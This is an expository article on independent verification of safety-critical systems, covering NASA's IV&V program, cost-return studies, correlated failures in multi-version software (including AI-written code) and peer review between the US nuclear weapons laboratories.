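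Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable, but recommended renaming them "Risk Cases" so that authors would look for dangers instead of setting out to prove that a system is safe. He also recommended that the military write these documents itself, keep them short, and give the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major role.

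## How a separate verification team works and whether it pays

A separate verification team works from the same requirements, trace tables and safety arguments as a review board. It costs money and takes the developers' time, but supporters of IV&V argue that it pays for itself because it finds errors while they are still cheap to correct.

### From choosing the software to closing a report

NASA's IV&V program, based in Fairmont, West Virginia, covers software. The agency's software engineering rules, NPR 7150.2D, require IV&V for projects in the top category, for second-category projects whose payloads can tolerate little risk, and for any other project that the head of safety and mission assurance selects. The project manager must give the IV&V team the source code and other material it needs, respond to the issues it raises, and track them until they are closed.

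NASA's Office of the Chief Engineer used to choose projects for IV&V each year by how likely their software was to fail and how bad the result would be, according to SpaceRef's *NASA OIG*. That method works only if someone knows what software NASA is building. SpaceRef's *NASA OIG* (2003) summarizes a 2003 audit by the agency's inspector general, which found that NASA had not made sure all relevant projects were assessed for IV&V and had not provided a complete list of them. One finding of NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Independent Verification and Validation Program* (2014), quoted by NASA Watch, was that NASA paid more than necessary to operate and maintain the West Virginia building.

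Once a project is in the program, the team decides which parts of the project's software to examine. *Defect evolution in a product line environment* (Zelkowitz and Rus, 2004) describes how a contractor did this for the Space Shuttle's flight software, which had IV&V from 1988. The contractor concentrated on the software for ascent and descent. It chose among three levels of effort by weighing how critical each component was, how risky its latest changes were, and how much money was available. At the lowest level, the team studied a proposed change, its requirements and its risks. The middle level added the code, the developer's test results, the documents and the safety assessment. At the highest level, the team also looked at how other systems did the same job and examined the testing in full. IV&V covered 15 of the Shuttle's software functions at first and six from 1992.

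Suppose a verification team is checking the software that opens and closes the thruster valves. It starts with the requirements, notices that none covers a command to fire again while a valve is still closing, and asks the developers to add one that does.

The team then reads the design and the code and finds that the program checks only once every 100 milliseconds whether a burn should end. The valve closes in 38 milliseconds and has passed its bench test, but fuel could flow for up to 138 milliseconds after the burn was meant to stop.

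Next the team looks at the tests. The developers tried burns of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 milliseconds, all multiples of 100, so the delay never appeared. The team asks for a burn of 1,210 milliseconds, which the software ends 90 milliseconds late. Some teams would run this test themselves, but the Shuttle team rarely ran its own tests and spent most of its time evaluating the developer's.

The team writes up the problem and rates its severity. On the Shuttle's five-point scale, level 1 meant a possible loss of control or explosion, and level 2 meant a failure to achieve the mission's objectives. Level 3 problems were visible to the crew but didn't threaten safety or the mission, and levels 4 and 5 covered issues such as typing errors and programming style. A telescope that swings off target after every burn would probably be rated level 2.

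A report can close when the developers show that the software is right and the document describing it is unclear, when they correct the code before the flight, or when NASA schedules the change for a later version. On the Shuttle, minor corrections often waited until the same code needed changing for another reason, because every change could introduce a new error and needed extensive testing. The more serious reports that had closed by mid-1999 had stayed open for an average of 284 days, and one for 3,049. Keeping track of the reports mattered more than closing them quickly, because the verification team had to sign a statement before each flight accounting for every critical issue.

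### Three kinds of independence

IEEE 1012, the professional standard for verification and validation, divides independence into three kinds. *Verification and Validation Without Independence* (Arthur and Nance, 2000) reproduces the definitions from the standard's 1998 edition.

Technical independence means that the team's members did not develop the software and that they form their own understanding of the problem and the proposed solution. A team that starts from the developers' explanation of the thruster timing may never ask how often the program checks the clock.

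Managerial independence means the team belongs to an organization separate from both the developers and the program's managers. The team chooses what to examine, how and when, and can submit its findings without pressure from the developers. Without this independence, a manager worried about the launch date could direct the team away from the thrusters.

Financial independence means that the developers' organization does not control the verification team's budget. If it did, it could let the team investigate the timing problem but withhold the money to finish.

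In the standard's "classical" form of IV&V, the team has all three kinds of independence. The standard generally calls for this form where a failure could cause deaths, loss of the mission, or serious financial or social loss. Many teams have less independence. The Shuttle team, for example, worked alongside the developers and reported to the same NASA managers, an arrangement that Zelkowitz and Rus class as "modified" because it gives up some managerial independence. Its budget was separate from the developer's, but both came from the Shuttle program. The standard treats all three kinds as compromised if the IV&V team works for the developers' company.

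These definitions concern people, authority and money. A team can meet all of them and still make the same mistakes as the developers, for instance because both groups learned the same methods.

### Two Goddard projects with a separate team

NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center tried a separate verification team on two projects that went into operation in August 1981. In *Methodology Evaluation*, Page compared them with two similar projects from 1978 and 1979. A contractor, Computer Sciences Corporation, built all four programs, which supported satellites from the ground. An average project of this kind took eight staff-years and produced 57,000 new lines of code.

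The verification team averaged only 1.1 full-time people and used 16% to 18% as much effort as the development. Its job was to check the requirements and design, run its own system tests, and report everything it found without fixing any of it. Its members came from another part of the same contractor, so this was a trial of a less independent form of IV&V.

Page judged the trial on seven measures, and it clearly succeeded on one of them. Requirements errors, as a share of all recorded errors, fell by 84% to 90%. The developers logged errors only from the start of coding, so the figure covers only errors that survived the design phase. The share probably fell because the verification team had already found the other requirements errors, and Page reports very few late surprises about what the software was supposed to do.

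The share of design errors that were complex, meaning they involved several parts of a program, did not fall. It was 26% and 23% on the projects with a separate team, compared with 23% and 18% on the earlier two. The share of all errors found after the start of acceptance testing, when the customer tries out the software, fell from 18% and 23% to 16% and 18%, but Page had hoped to halve it. Correcting a late error cost as much as before. System and acceptance testing took slightly less of the budget than on the earlier projects, but no less than the average for such work. In operation, both programs had more errors per thousand lines than usual.

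The last measure was cost per line of code, which was about 85% higher for the two projects than for the earlier pair. Part of the gap arises because the earlier projects were unusually cheap. Development alone took 2.2 staff-months per thousand lines on the two later projects, and the verification team raised the total to about 2.6. The average for 12 projects of this kind was 1.7, so the two projects cost about 50% more than average. That increase is still far more than the team's own wages. Page blames the time that developers spent dealing with the team, along with "some other problems".

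Page cautions that this was the first use of the method at Goddard and that the people involved made many mistakes with it. In Page's experience, a new method starts to suit its surroundings only on the third attempt. The two teams also competed for the same unreliable computers, on which developers already lost 20% to 40% of their scheduled time to breakdowns and launch delays. Page still expected IV&V to be worthwhile on ground projects of at least 10 to 12 staff-years, and on flight software projects of at least five or six, because flight software has to be more reliable. *A practical experience with independent verification and validation*, another account of the experiment, likewise limits its negative conclusion to "these cases".

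### Two more favorable studies

Arthur, Gröner and colleagues (1999), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of independent verification and validation*, examined an IV&V method that the US Army had developed. NASA's Langley Research Center paid for the study. According to its technical report, *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (1998), the researchers set up two development groups with the same requirements, but only one had an IV&V team. They recorded the errors each group found and how long it took to remove them. Arthur and Groener (1997), in *An Assessment of SEES Based on Operational Experiences*, date the experiment to fall 1995.

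The group with the separate team found errors one phase earlier and needed half the effort to remove them. Its finished software was also more reliable and better documented. The comparison was fairer than Goddard's because both groups worked from the same requirements, whereas each Goddard project supported a different satellite.

But there was only one group of each kind. If one group simply had better programmers, the results could look the same, and a statistical test on the individual errors cannot rule this out. Arthur and Nance say that both groups did some verification and validation and only one did it independently, but that group also had the IV&V team added to it, so the benefit may have come partly from having more people check the work. Halving the effort of removing errors also does not show that the project cost less, because someone had to pay the team that found them.

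Neal, McCaugherty and colleagues (1997), in *A Case Study of IV&V Cost Effectiveness*, studied software that updated the Space Shuttle's flight settings on the day of launch. They went through 100 reports by the IV&V team and counted 695 errors. In the five components that had the usual requirements and design documents, the team found 88% of the reported errors before coding began. In the other four, which lacked some or all of these documents, it found only 25% before coding. The researchers concluded that IV&V had reduced the software's lifetime cost, and that it was most cost-effective when it started with the requirements.

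The numbers include only errors that the IV&V team found, and a team that receives nothing before the code cannot find errors in earlier work. They also don't show when the developers would have found the same errors on their own. Neal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not rank the errors by severity and had no figures for actual costs, so they took their savings figures from earlier studies. Neal's co-author McCaugherty worked for Intermetrics, the company that performed the IV&V, and the Intermetrics manager of that work assigned each report to a phase.

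### Why the studies disagree

The three studies differ more on whether a separate team benefits the project than on what the team finds. In all three, the team caught errors early when it had requirements to read. Goddard's results are worse partly because Page also measured the finished software and the total cost, neither of which the launch-day study measured. Arthur and colleagues tested the finished software, but their published savings concern removing errors.

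Chance could account for much of the remaining difference. Goddard had two projects on each side, the experiment had one group on each, and the launch-day study had no comparison project. One difficult customer or one excellent programmer could have changed any of the results.

The size of the project matters too, as some of Page's figures show. System and acceptance testing took about 30% of Goddard's development budget. If half of that went on correcting errors, and the team made all those corrections one phase earlier, at half the cost, the project would save 7.5% of its development cost. Maintenance cost about another 15%. Even if the team also halved that, the total saving would be 15%, which is less than the team cost. Projects that face years of expensive maintenance, or whose failure could kill people, have more to gain.

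Who carried out the research also matters. Arthur and Nance argue openly for IV&V, and the launch-day study had an author from the contractor it evaluated. Page worked for the company that supplied both Goddard teams but still reported a failure, which makes the negative result more credible. However, that result covers only a first attempt on small projects.

### What late corrections cost

Page also measured how the effort to correct an error at Goddard depended on when someone found it. The table gives this effort as a multiple of the average effort to correct an error on that project.

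| When the error was found | The two earlier projects | The two with a separate team |
|---|---|---|
| Coding and testing of single units | 0.47 and 0.43 | 0.58 and 0.49 |
| System testing | 1.00 and 1.09 | 1.30 and 1.08 |
| Acceptance testing | 2.31 and 2.23 | 2.31 and 2.26 |
| Operation | 4.85 and 4.53 | 4.09 and 3.54 |

An error found in operation took about seven to ten times as much effort to correct as one found during coding, which fits the common rule that the effort doubles with each phase. However, the table compares different errors, and those not found until operation may have been harder to correct at any stage.

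Many engineers quote a much steeper curve from Barry Boehm's 1981 textbook *Software Engineering Economics*. For large projects, the book puts the cost of correcting a requirements error during coding at 20 times the cost of correcting it during the requirements phase, and at 100 times once the system is in operation. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced nearly every later citation of the effect to that book or to related work by Boehm. The book's data came from large systems of the 1970s at IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies, and nobody published the individual measurements.

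Other evidence varies widely. Menzies and colleagues cite a study of five NASA projects whose results matched Boehm's curve, and a report from IBM that errors in large projects cost 117 times as much after delivery. But at NASA's Johnson Space Center, certain minor defects took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late. On a missile defense system with a million lines of code, changes to the design took only about twice the effort of changes during coding and testing.

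Menzies and colleagues examined 171 commercial software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found that issues left until later were not consistently or substantially harder to resolve. They suggest that modern programming tools have made late changes easier than in the days of punched cards. All the projects used the Team Software Process, a method promoted by the employer of two of the researchers. The researchers argue that the method mostly records a team's work and does not change it enough to remove a large effect of delay.

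The finding weakens the case for IV&V on ordinary commercial software. It applies less directly to a spacecraft, where a one-line change can require repeating weeks of tests, and not at all to an error that destroys the spacecraft before anyone can correct it.

### Testing the claimed returns

Estimates of IV&V's cost are fairly consistent. Arthur and Nance cite a range of 10% to 18% of development cost, with lower percentages for larger projects, and Goddard's team was near the top of that range. Estimates of its savings vary much more. A 1981 study for the US Air Force, which Arthur and Nance also cite, found that projects recovered 20% to 28% of the cost of IV&V if it began with coding, and 92% (a small loss) to 180% if it began with the requirements. Zelkowitz and Rus cite a later study of NASA software that found returns of 1.3 to 1.8.

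NASA has also claimed a return of 83 to 1. An invented example shows what a figure like this depends on. A project has a development budget of $10 million and spends $1.5 million on IV&V. The team finds 100 requirements errors, and the developers correct each one immediately for $2,000. The saving is what the corrections would have cost later minus the $200,000 spent on them now.

| Assumption about each error without IV&V | Later cost per error | Total saving | Return per dollar |
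|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting it later costs no more | $2,000 | $0 | $0 |
| The cost doubles over each of three phases | $16,000 | $1.4 million | $0.93 |
| It survives until coding, on Boehm's curve | $40,000 | $3.8 million | $2.53 |
| It survives until operation, on Boehm's curve | $200,000 | $19.8 million | $13.20 |

The team does the same work in every row. The return varies from nothing to more than 13 to 1 because the rows use different assumptions about what would have happened without the team, which nobody observed. The return in the last row depends on the assumption that the developers, the review boards and the customer's testers would have caught none of the 100 errors.

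The calculation also leaves out the developers' time. Before the Goddard trial, Page estimated that dealing with the team would take 10% of the development effort. In the example, that adds $1 million and reduces the highest return from $13.20 to about $8. The actual increase in development cost at Goddard was about three times Page's estimate.

A return of 83 to 1 in this example would need savings of $124.5 million, more than six times the figure in the last row. Avoiding repair costs alone would not save that much, but preventing a disaster could. If the team prevented the otherwise certain loss of a $125 million spacecraft, the return would be 83 to 1. If the chance of loss had been one in ten, the expected saving would be $12.5 million and the return about 8 to 1. A ratio as large as 83 to 1 therefore depends mostly on estimates of how likely the disaster was and whether someone else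 would have found the error first.

Between 1988 and mid-1999, the IV&V team for the Shuttle's flight software filed 777 reports, 164 of them in the three most serious levels. About half of those 164 led to no change in the software. The other 80 led to corrections or proposed changes, and 13 of these concerned problems that could have endangered a mission. The team was a small part of the whole effort. On the ten releases that Zelkowitz and Rus examined in detail, it raised 24 serious issues before release and 27 afterward, while the developer of the main flight system recorded 886 defects before release and 209 afterward.

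Before IV&V began, Shuttle missions flew with nine software errors of the highest severity. Only one such error has flown in software released since, and it was in code that never ran. The drop is encouraging, but three of the earlier nine were also in code that never ran, and Zelkowitz and Rus accept that other improvements in development may have contributed.

The team's budget in the last years of the period was $3 million to $3.5 million a year, about 3% of what NASA spent on developing and checking the software. If the budget was similar throughout, each of the 80 changes cost between $430,000 and $500,000, and each of the 13 most dangerous problems cost about $3 million to find. That expense is easy to justify for a vehicle that carried a crew, even if everyone else would have caught 12 of the 13. It would be hard to justify for Goddard's ground software, which an average team built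 in eight staff-years and which engineers could still correct after launch.

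## How much independence reviewers need

A second reviewer helps only by catching flaws that the first one missed. If both were taught that valves close as fast in the cold as on a warm bench, both will approve the thruster valve, and so will a third reviewer with the same training. The value of a second check depends on the second reviewer's skill and on how much their mistakes differ from the first reviewer's.

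### The chance that both reviewers miss a flaw

Let p1 and p2 be the shares of flaws that two reviewers miss, and let r be the correlation between their misses. If r is 0, a miss by one reviewer says nothing about whether the other will miss the same flaw. If r is 1, they miss exactly the same flaws. The chance that both miss a flaw is:

p1·p2 + r·√(p1(1−p1)p2(1−p2))

The first term is the chance if the misses are independent, and the second adds the overlap. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives the same sum for two programs that may fail on the same input, with the second term written as a covariance.

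Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of flaws. If r is 0, both miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If r is 0.5, the square root is 0.21, and adding half of that (10.5%) to the 9% gives 19.5%. If r is 1, both miss the same 30%, so the second reviewer finds nothing the first missed.

In a design with 100 flaws, the first reviewer misses 30. A second reviewer working independently would catch 21 of those, but one whose misses correlate at 0.5 with the first reviewer's would catch only 10 or 11. Either would find 70 flaws working alone, so their individual records don't show which of them to hire. A weaker reviewer who misses half of all flaws, but independently of the first reviewer, can be a better choice than the correlated one, because the joint miss rate would be 15% instead of 19.5%.

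### Programs that fail together

The best-known test of independence comes from N-version programming, a software method in which several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority decides the output. The method is appealing because if two programs each fail once in 1,000 uses, and their failures are independent, they will fail together once in a million.

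Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. After each version had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

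Six of the versions never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with the roughly 126 expected from the paper's statistics if failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

When failures are rare, even a modest correlation can make two programs fail together far more often. In one pair, a Virginia program failed on 2,297 inputs and a California program failed on 936. Independent programs with those failure rates would have failed together on about two inputs, but these failed together on 325. That is about 150 times as many, although the formula gives an r of only 0.22.

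About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. The specification was clear, but the programmers had made the same geometry mistake. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also shared several faults with others.

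### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized the result. They argued that the programmers were students writing small programs for a class with no required method, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment, six two-person teams wrote flight control software in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical.

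Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no sign that the UCLA group had tested whether failures were independent. They also pointed out that the UCLA specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams little room to differ. A NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, whose team included one of the critics, then also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently.

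Knight and Leveson were right on the narrow question. Their critics' belief that stricter development would reduce shared faults could still be true, but nobody in the dispute had tested it. The UCLA figures give some reason to doubt it, because tests after acceptance uncovered five more faults, two of them identical. Ordinary testing may tend to miss shared faults, since the people who write the tests can misunderstand the same things as the programmers.

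Using several versions still reduced failures in the experiment. When Knight and Leveson combined their programs in threes, with a majority vote, the average failure rate fell from 0.0007 to 0.00004. The reduction was smaller than it would have been if the programs had failed independently, and some groups of three did worse than some single programs.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents and found a similar result. There were 429 joint failures, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found that using different language models reduces the overlap in failures but does not eliminate it.

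### Why separate work still produces shared errors

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why programs written by people who never communicate should be expected to fail on the same inputs. In their model, some inputs are harder than others, and an input's difficulty is the share of all programmers whose program would fail on it. If one program fails on an input, that input is probably a hard one, so a second program is more likely to fail on it too.

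The same reasoning applies to reviewers and flaws. If a flaw's difficulty d is the probability that a reviewer misses it, two reviewers working separately both miss it with probability d². The average of d² over all flaws equals the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty. That variance is the extra overlap in what the reviewers miss, and it is zero only if every flaw is equally hard to find.

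The model also implies that a board loses much of the value of an unusual member if it reports only what most members noticed. Suppose 60% of reviewers would miss a certain flaw. If any one of three reviewers can put it on the record, it gets through only when all three miss it, which happens 22% of the time. If two of the three must agree that it is a flaw, it gets through 65% of the time, which is worse than the 60% for a single reviewer.

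Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods. What is hard with one method may be easy with another, so the teams' failures can overlap less, and in principle even less than independent failures would.

In an invented example, half of a design's flaws are in the drawings and half are in the timing of the software. The first reviewer misses 10% of the drawing flaws and 50% of the timing flaws, or 30% overall. Each of the three possible colleagues below also misses 30% overall.

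| Second reviewer misses | Both miss a drawing flaw | Both miss a timing flaw | Both miss an average flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of drawing flaws, 50% of timing flaws | 1% | 25% | 13% |
| 30% of each | 3% | 15% | 9% |
| 50% of drawing flaws, 10% of timing flaws | 5% | 5% | 5% |

*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) reports a laboratory experiment on railway signaling in which 27 students looked for faults by reading code and 36 by running tests. Each of the two programs contained eight faults taken from real signaling work. Code readers missed 43% of the faults on average and testers missed 48%, but they often missed different ones. For example, 94% of testers missed one fault that only 15% of readers missed.

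From these figures, the researchers calculated that two rounds of code reading would leave 24.4% of the faults undetected and two rounds of testing 30.6%. One round of each would leave 18.9%, slightly less than the 20.6% expected if readers and testers missed faults independently. In the formula, r is about 0.26 between two readers and about −0.07 between a reader and a tester. The calculation assumes that the people work separately, and 16 faults are a small sample. In one of the two programs, the misses of readers and testers were slightly positively correlated, but combining the methods still left fewer faults than repeating either one.

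### What two organizations can still share

The two programs that shared 325 failures were written by students on opposite sides of the United States who had probably never met. Putting a second team in another building or company keeps it from copying the developers' work, but the two teams may still share several sources of error.

The two teams may have learned the same rule of thumb about how valves behave in the cold. They may run the same simulation program, which leaves out the stiffness of cold seals. They may use the same estimate of the spacecraft's mass, so that both calculate the wrong burn time. And if both start from the 50-millisecond requirement, which someone copied from a heavier spacecraft, both will confirm that the valve meets it. For the teams to make different errors, some of these inputs have to differ as well as the people. The second team could start from the telescope's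 pointing goal, use another simulation, or test a valve in a cold chamber instead of calculating its closing time.

The project also can't assume that these changes have reduced r to zero. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can establish independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs, because it would take too much testing. To be 99% confident that a safety system fails no more than once in 10,000 demands, engineers must see it handle about 46,000 demands without a failure, and that number grows tenfold with each tenfold reduction in the target failure rate.

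Measurement is more practical for human reviewers because their miss rates are much higher. A project could plant known flaws in a copy of a design, as the railway researchers did with their programs, and record which reviewers miss which flaws. The result would still be optimistic if the real design had a kind of flaw that nobody thought to plant.

### What distance costs

Keeping people apart also stops them from sharing useful information. Airbus used diverse software, in which separate teams write different versions of the same program, in the A320's flight controls. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because the separation would have restricted communication between software engineers and system engineers. That communication is an important defense against errors in the requirements, which would affect every version.

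An outside reviewer also starts out knowing less about the design. A study of code review at Microsoft, quoted on the blog Entropic Thoughts, found that programmers considered only 33% of a reviewer's comments useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the code. By the reviewer's third time there, the figure was about 67%, and by the fourth it matched the project's long-term average.

Turzo and Bosu found no significant link between a reviewer's experience with a file and the usefulness of the review, although general coding experience did help. They also found that reviews were less useful when the two people involved had often reviewed each other's work, and they recommend discouraging such pairings.

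The two results conflict on whether knowing the code helps, but Turzo and Bosu's warning concerns familiarity with a colleague. A reviewer can study a design closely without reviewing the same engineer's work year after year. But neither study settles how independent a reviewer should be. Both concern everyday code review rather than separate verification teams, and a comment can be useful without catching a serious flaw. When the programmer judges usefulness, a comment that questions the whole approach may be rated poorly because it is unwelcome.

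Developers may also resist independent review because they have to explain their work to outsiders, answer reports that rest on misunderstandings, and defend choices they made months ago. At Goddard, development cost more than expected partly because developers spent time dealing with the separate team. Developers who have answered ten mistaken reports about the thrusters may also give too little attention to an eleventh that is correct.

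The formula gives the share of flaws an outsider can miss and still be a better choice than an insider. An insider who misses 30% of flaws, and whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first reviewer's, leaves 19.5% undetected. An outsider whose misses are uncorrelated with the first reviewer's does better only if they miss less than 65%. If the Microsoft figures apply here, outsiders can learn quickly, so a project may gain more by giving them time with the design than by replacing them with insiders.

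How they learn it matters too, because a reviewer who begins with the developers' briefing may pick up their assumptions along with the facts. One sensible order is to work out from the requirements and the physics how fast the valve must close, write down the answer, and then ask the developers how they got theirs. The conversation can still correct the reviewer's misunderstandings, and any difference between the two answers is already on paper.

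### Matching the protection to the danger

The three kinds of independence in IEEE 1012 protect against different risks. Managerial independence protects against pressure, which can affect even skilled reviewers in the same way. If two of them report to the same manager, both may leave out a finding that would delay the launch.

Financial independence protects reviewers against a lack of funds only if their separate budget is large enough. It doesn't help a reviewer who never thought of testing the valve in the cold.

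Technical independence is what protects reviewers from sharing the developers' mistakes, and an organization chart is poor evidence of it. Better evidence would be a list of what the reviewers took from the developers, including data, software, models and requirements, showing which items they checked themselves. If the 50-millisecond limit is on that list and nobody has checked it, the reviewers are not independent on that point, even if they work for a separate organization.

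## Competing laboratories that check each other's nuclear weapon designs

A reviewer from outside a project usually has to learn the design before finding anything wrong with it. The United States reduces this problem for nuclear weapons by keeping two laboratories that can review each other's designs. Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California both design nuclear explosive packages, the parts of warheads that produce the nuclear explosion, so each has reviewers with the skills to do the work they are checking.

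A third laboratory, Sandia, handles the non-nuclear parts and fits the warhead to its missile or aircraft. No other US organization has the same range of expertise, so Sandia has to find outside reviewers in industry, universities, the military and Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, oversees all three laboratories.

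### When a nuclear test settled the matter

Los Alamos opened in 1943 and Livermore in 1952. According to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), a second laboratory reduced the risk that all the country's designers would have the same blind spots. The physicist Edward Teller and others also thought Los Alamos was doing too little to develop a hydrogen bomb. Livermore's job was to pursue designs different from those at Los Alamos. Its first few designs failed in tests in 1953 and 1954, and it began to succeed in 1955.

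The two laboratories held more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War. They reviewed each other's work less often and less formally than they do now, because a nuclear test would show whether a design worked. Test results sometimes differed strikingly from the best predictions. Analysis by a rival could also expose a bad idea, as when Los Alamos showed that an x-ray laser powered by a nuclear bomb, which Livermore had already begun to develop and test, was not feasible.

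The last US nuclear test, the country's 1,054th, took place on September 23, 1992 (Grant, *Bridging Divider*, 2021). Since then, the laboratories have relied on computer simulations, records of old tests, and experiments that produce no nuclear explosion. A simulation can't settle a dispute the way a test did, because it rests on assumptions that the other laboratory may not accept.

The first intensive review under the new conditions covered the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. In 1996 and 1997, two teams, one from each design laboratory with its Sandia partners, separately assessed the warhead's design, its test history and the condition of stored weapons. The government did not repeat this review and turned to smaller ones that people found less cumbersome.

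### How the yearly assessment works

In 2008 NNSA and the directors of the two design laboratories created the Independent Nuclear Weapons Assessment Process. The director responsible for a warhead specifies questions about its safety, reliability and effectiveness, and a team from the other laboratory investigates them. *The Annual Assessment Reporting Process* (Shalles, 2020) lists four Livermore teams that assess Los Alamos weapons, one each for the B61 bomb and the W76, W78 and W88 warheads. Los Alamos teams assess Livermore's weapons.

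The U.S. Code gives these teams access to all the data from past underground tests and from inspections of stored weapons. They must do their own calculations and pursue their own experiments. They use their own computer models, which makes the process closer to IV&V than to a design review. In 2015 the two laboratories had different simulation codes and models of how plutonium behaves. When their results are similar, the laboratories tend to trust them. When the results differ, they look for the reason. This work resolved some long-standing differences about plutonium.

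Two teams can agree on a prediction and still disagree on how far to trust it. The laboratories express their confidence as a ratio, Q = M/U, where M is the margin and U is the uncertainty in that margin. If a thruster valve should close in 38 milliseconds and the limit is 50, the margin is 12 milliseconds. The ratio is 3 if the designers think the prediction could be wrong by 4 milliseconds, but 1.2 if a second team thinks it could be wrong by 10. The National Academies observe that this method depends heavily on expert judgment, and therefore on people who can challenge that judgment.

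The other laboratory's team is one of several groups that check the weapons each year:

| Who checks | What they examine | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|
| A team from the other design laboratory | One weapon, using its own models and calculations | The director responsible for the weapon |
| A "red team" with experts from all three laboratories | The responsible laboratory's assessment and the other laboratory's evaluation | The same director |
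| A group of retired weapons experts | The whole stockpile, through briefings each June | The commander of US Strategic Command |

On the Los Alamos schedule that Shalles describes, the Livermore teams give preliminary reports to the technical staff in April and brief the director in August. The director signs an annual letter on the weapons by the end of September, but the teams' written reports don't come until December, so the director has to rely on the briefing and the earlier drafts. The April reports give the staff a chance to correct misunderstandings, but also to try to talk the reviewers out of a finding before the director hears it.

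Of the three kinds of independence in IEEE 1012, the arrangement is strong on technical independence but weaker on managerial independence, because the director under review chooses the questions and receives the answers. The law provides some protection by requiring the director to summarize the other laboratory's results and the red team's findings in a letter, and to state whether a nuclear test is necessary to resolve any problem. The secretaries of energy and defense must pass the letter to the president "without change", and the president forwards it to Congress. But all of this is secret, and only the red teams are compulsory. NNSA's administrator can decide whether to set up the teams from the other laboratory.

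### What the National Academies found

Congress ordered the 2015 study and NNSA paid for it. The committee's members came from universities, industry and national laboratories, and all had security clearances. After an open meeting in June 2014, they visited each of the three laboratories and held classified sessions where necessary. The committee sent questions in advance, but each laboratory chose its own speakers. Senior managers from all three laboratories attended.

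The committee judged peer review at the laboratories to be "healthy and robust". Each laboratory took part in roughly 800 reviews a year, about half of them purely internal. The committee also reported that in-house reviews at Sandia had missed a mathematical error in the design of a safety signal. A reviewer from the Atomic Weapons Establishment who had not worked on weapons systems found it, and the Air Force made changes. Los Alamos and Livermore had disagreed about how much the aging of plutonium mattered until someone with experience of nuclear fuel, but not of weapons, suggested an approach that both adopted.

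In both cases, the decisive contribution came from outside the three laboratories. A competing laboratory can repeat a difficult calculation, but its staff have spent their careers on the same problems as the designers. These cases suggest that Los Alamos and Livermore still need reviewers with other backgrounds, even if those reviewers could not design a weapon themselves.

A National Academies committee found few cases in which a review had led to a major change of course, and no clear case in which one had missed a problem. It attributed this to the teams being good and usually getting things right. It also thought the greatest benefit might come before the review, when designers recheck their calculations and notice their own mistakes.

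The evidence also fits a less favorable explanation. Managers who choose the speakers have little reason to present their worst failures. Without nuclear tests, a flaw that every reviewer missed could remain unknown. The in-house reviews missed the Sandia error, even though a later reviewer caught it. The committee could examine classified details that outsiders can't, but readers have to take its judgment largely on trust.

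Finding a problem did not always lead to a solution. In one case at Sandia, a review's findings were not solid enough to persuade the production team to pay for a full repair. In other cases, the Air Force or Navy decided not to make the recommended changes, perhaps because of cost or other priorities.

The committee recommended different improvements for each type of laboratory. Los Alamos and Livermore had written procedures for the yearly assessment and for major refurbishments, but little guidance on when other work needed a review, who should take part or how to respond to findings. The committee asked them to write that guidance and to keep separate design capabilities that use different methods. Sandia had just finished good written guidance, but seldom brought outsiders into reviews of components. The committee asked Sandia to include outsiders more often and to have independent teams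 produce competing designs for its most important problems.

### Why the committee also wanted competition

Unlike a review, a competition produces a second design for the same requirements. Reviewers of the thruster valve might ask for a stronger spring. A rival team might stop the fuel with a shared valve upstream, and the project could then compare the two designs on mass and reliability. The committee did not count competition as peer review, but a second design can work as a check because it reveals options that the first team overlooked or rejected too soon.

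The committee was more worried about competition than about review. The United States had held no full competition for a nuclear explosive package since 1992. Designers had done paper and computer studies but had not engineered and built a prototype, so they never learned whether their designs were practical to make. Refurbishing old warheads was no substitute, because it largely meant rebuilding the original designs. The two design laboratories had fewer and fewer staff with hands-on experience of designing or testing a weapon, and the committee expected them to have none within a decade or so.

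This loss also threatens review. The committee defines a peer as someone who could have done the work under review. Reviewing other people's calculations does not teach a young engineer how a design that looked good on paper turned out in the workshop. Two laboratories could keep reviewing each other every year while both lost the experience that made their judgments valuable.

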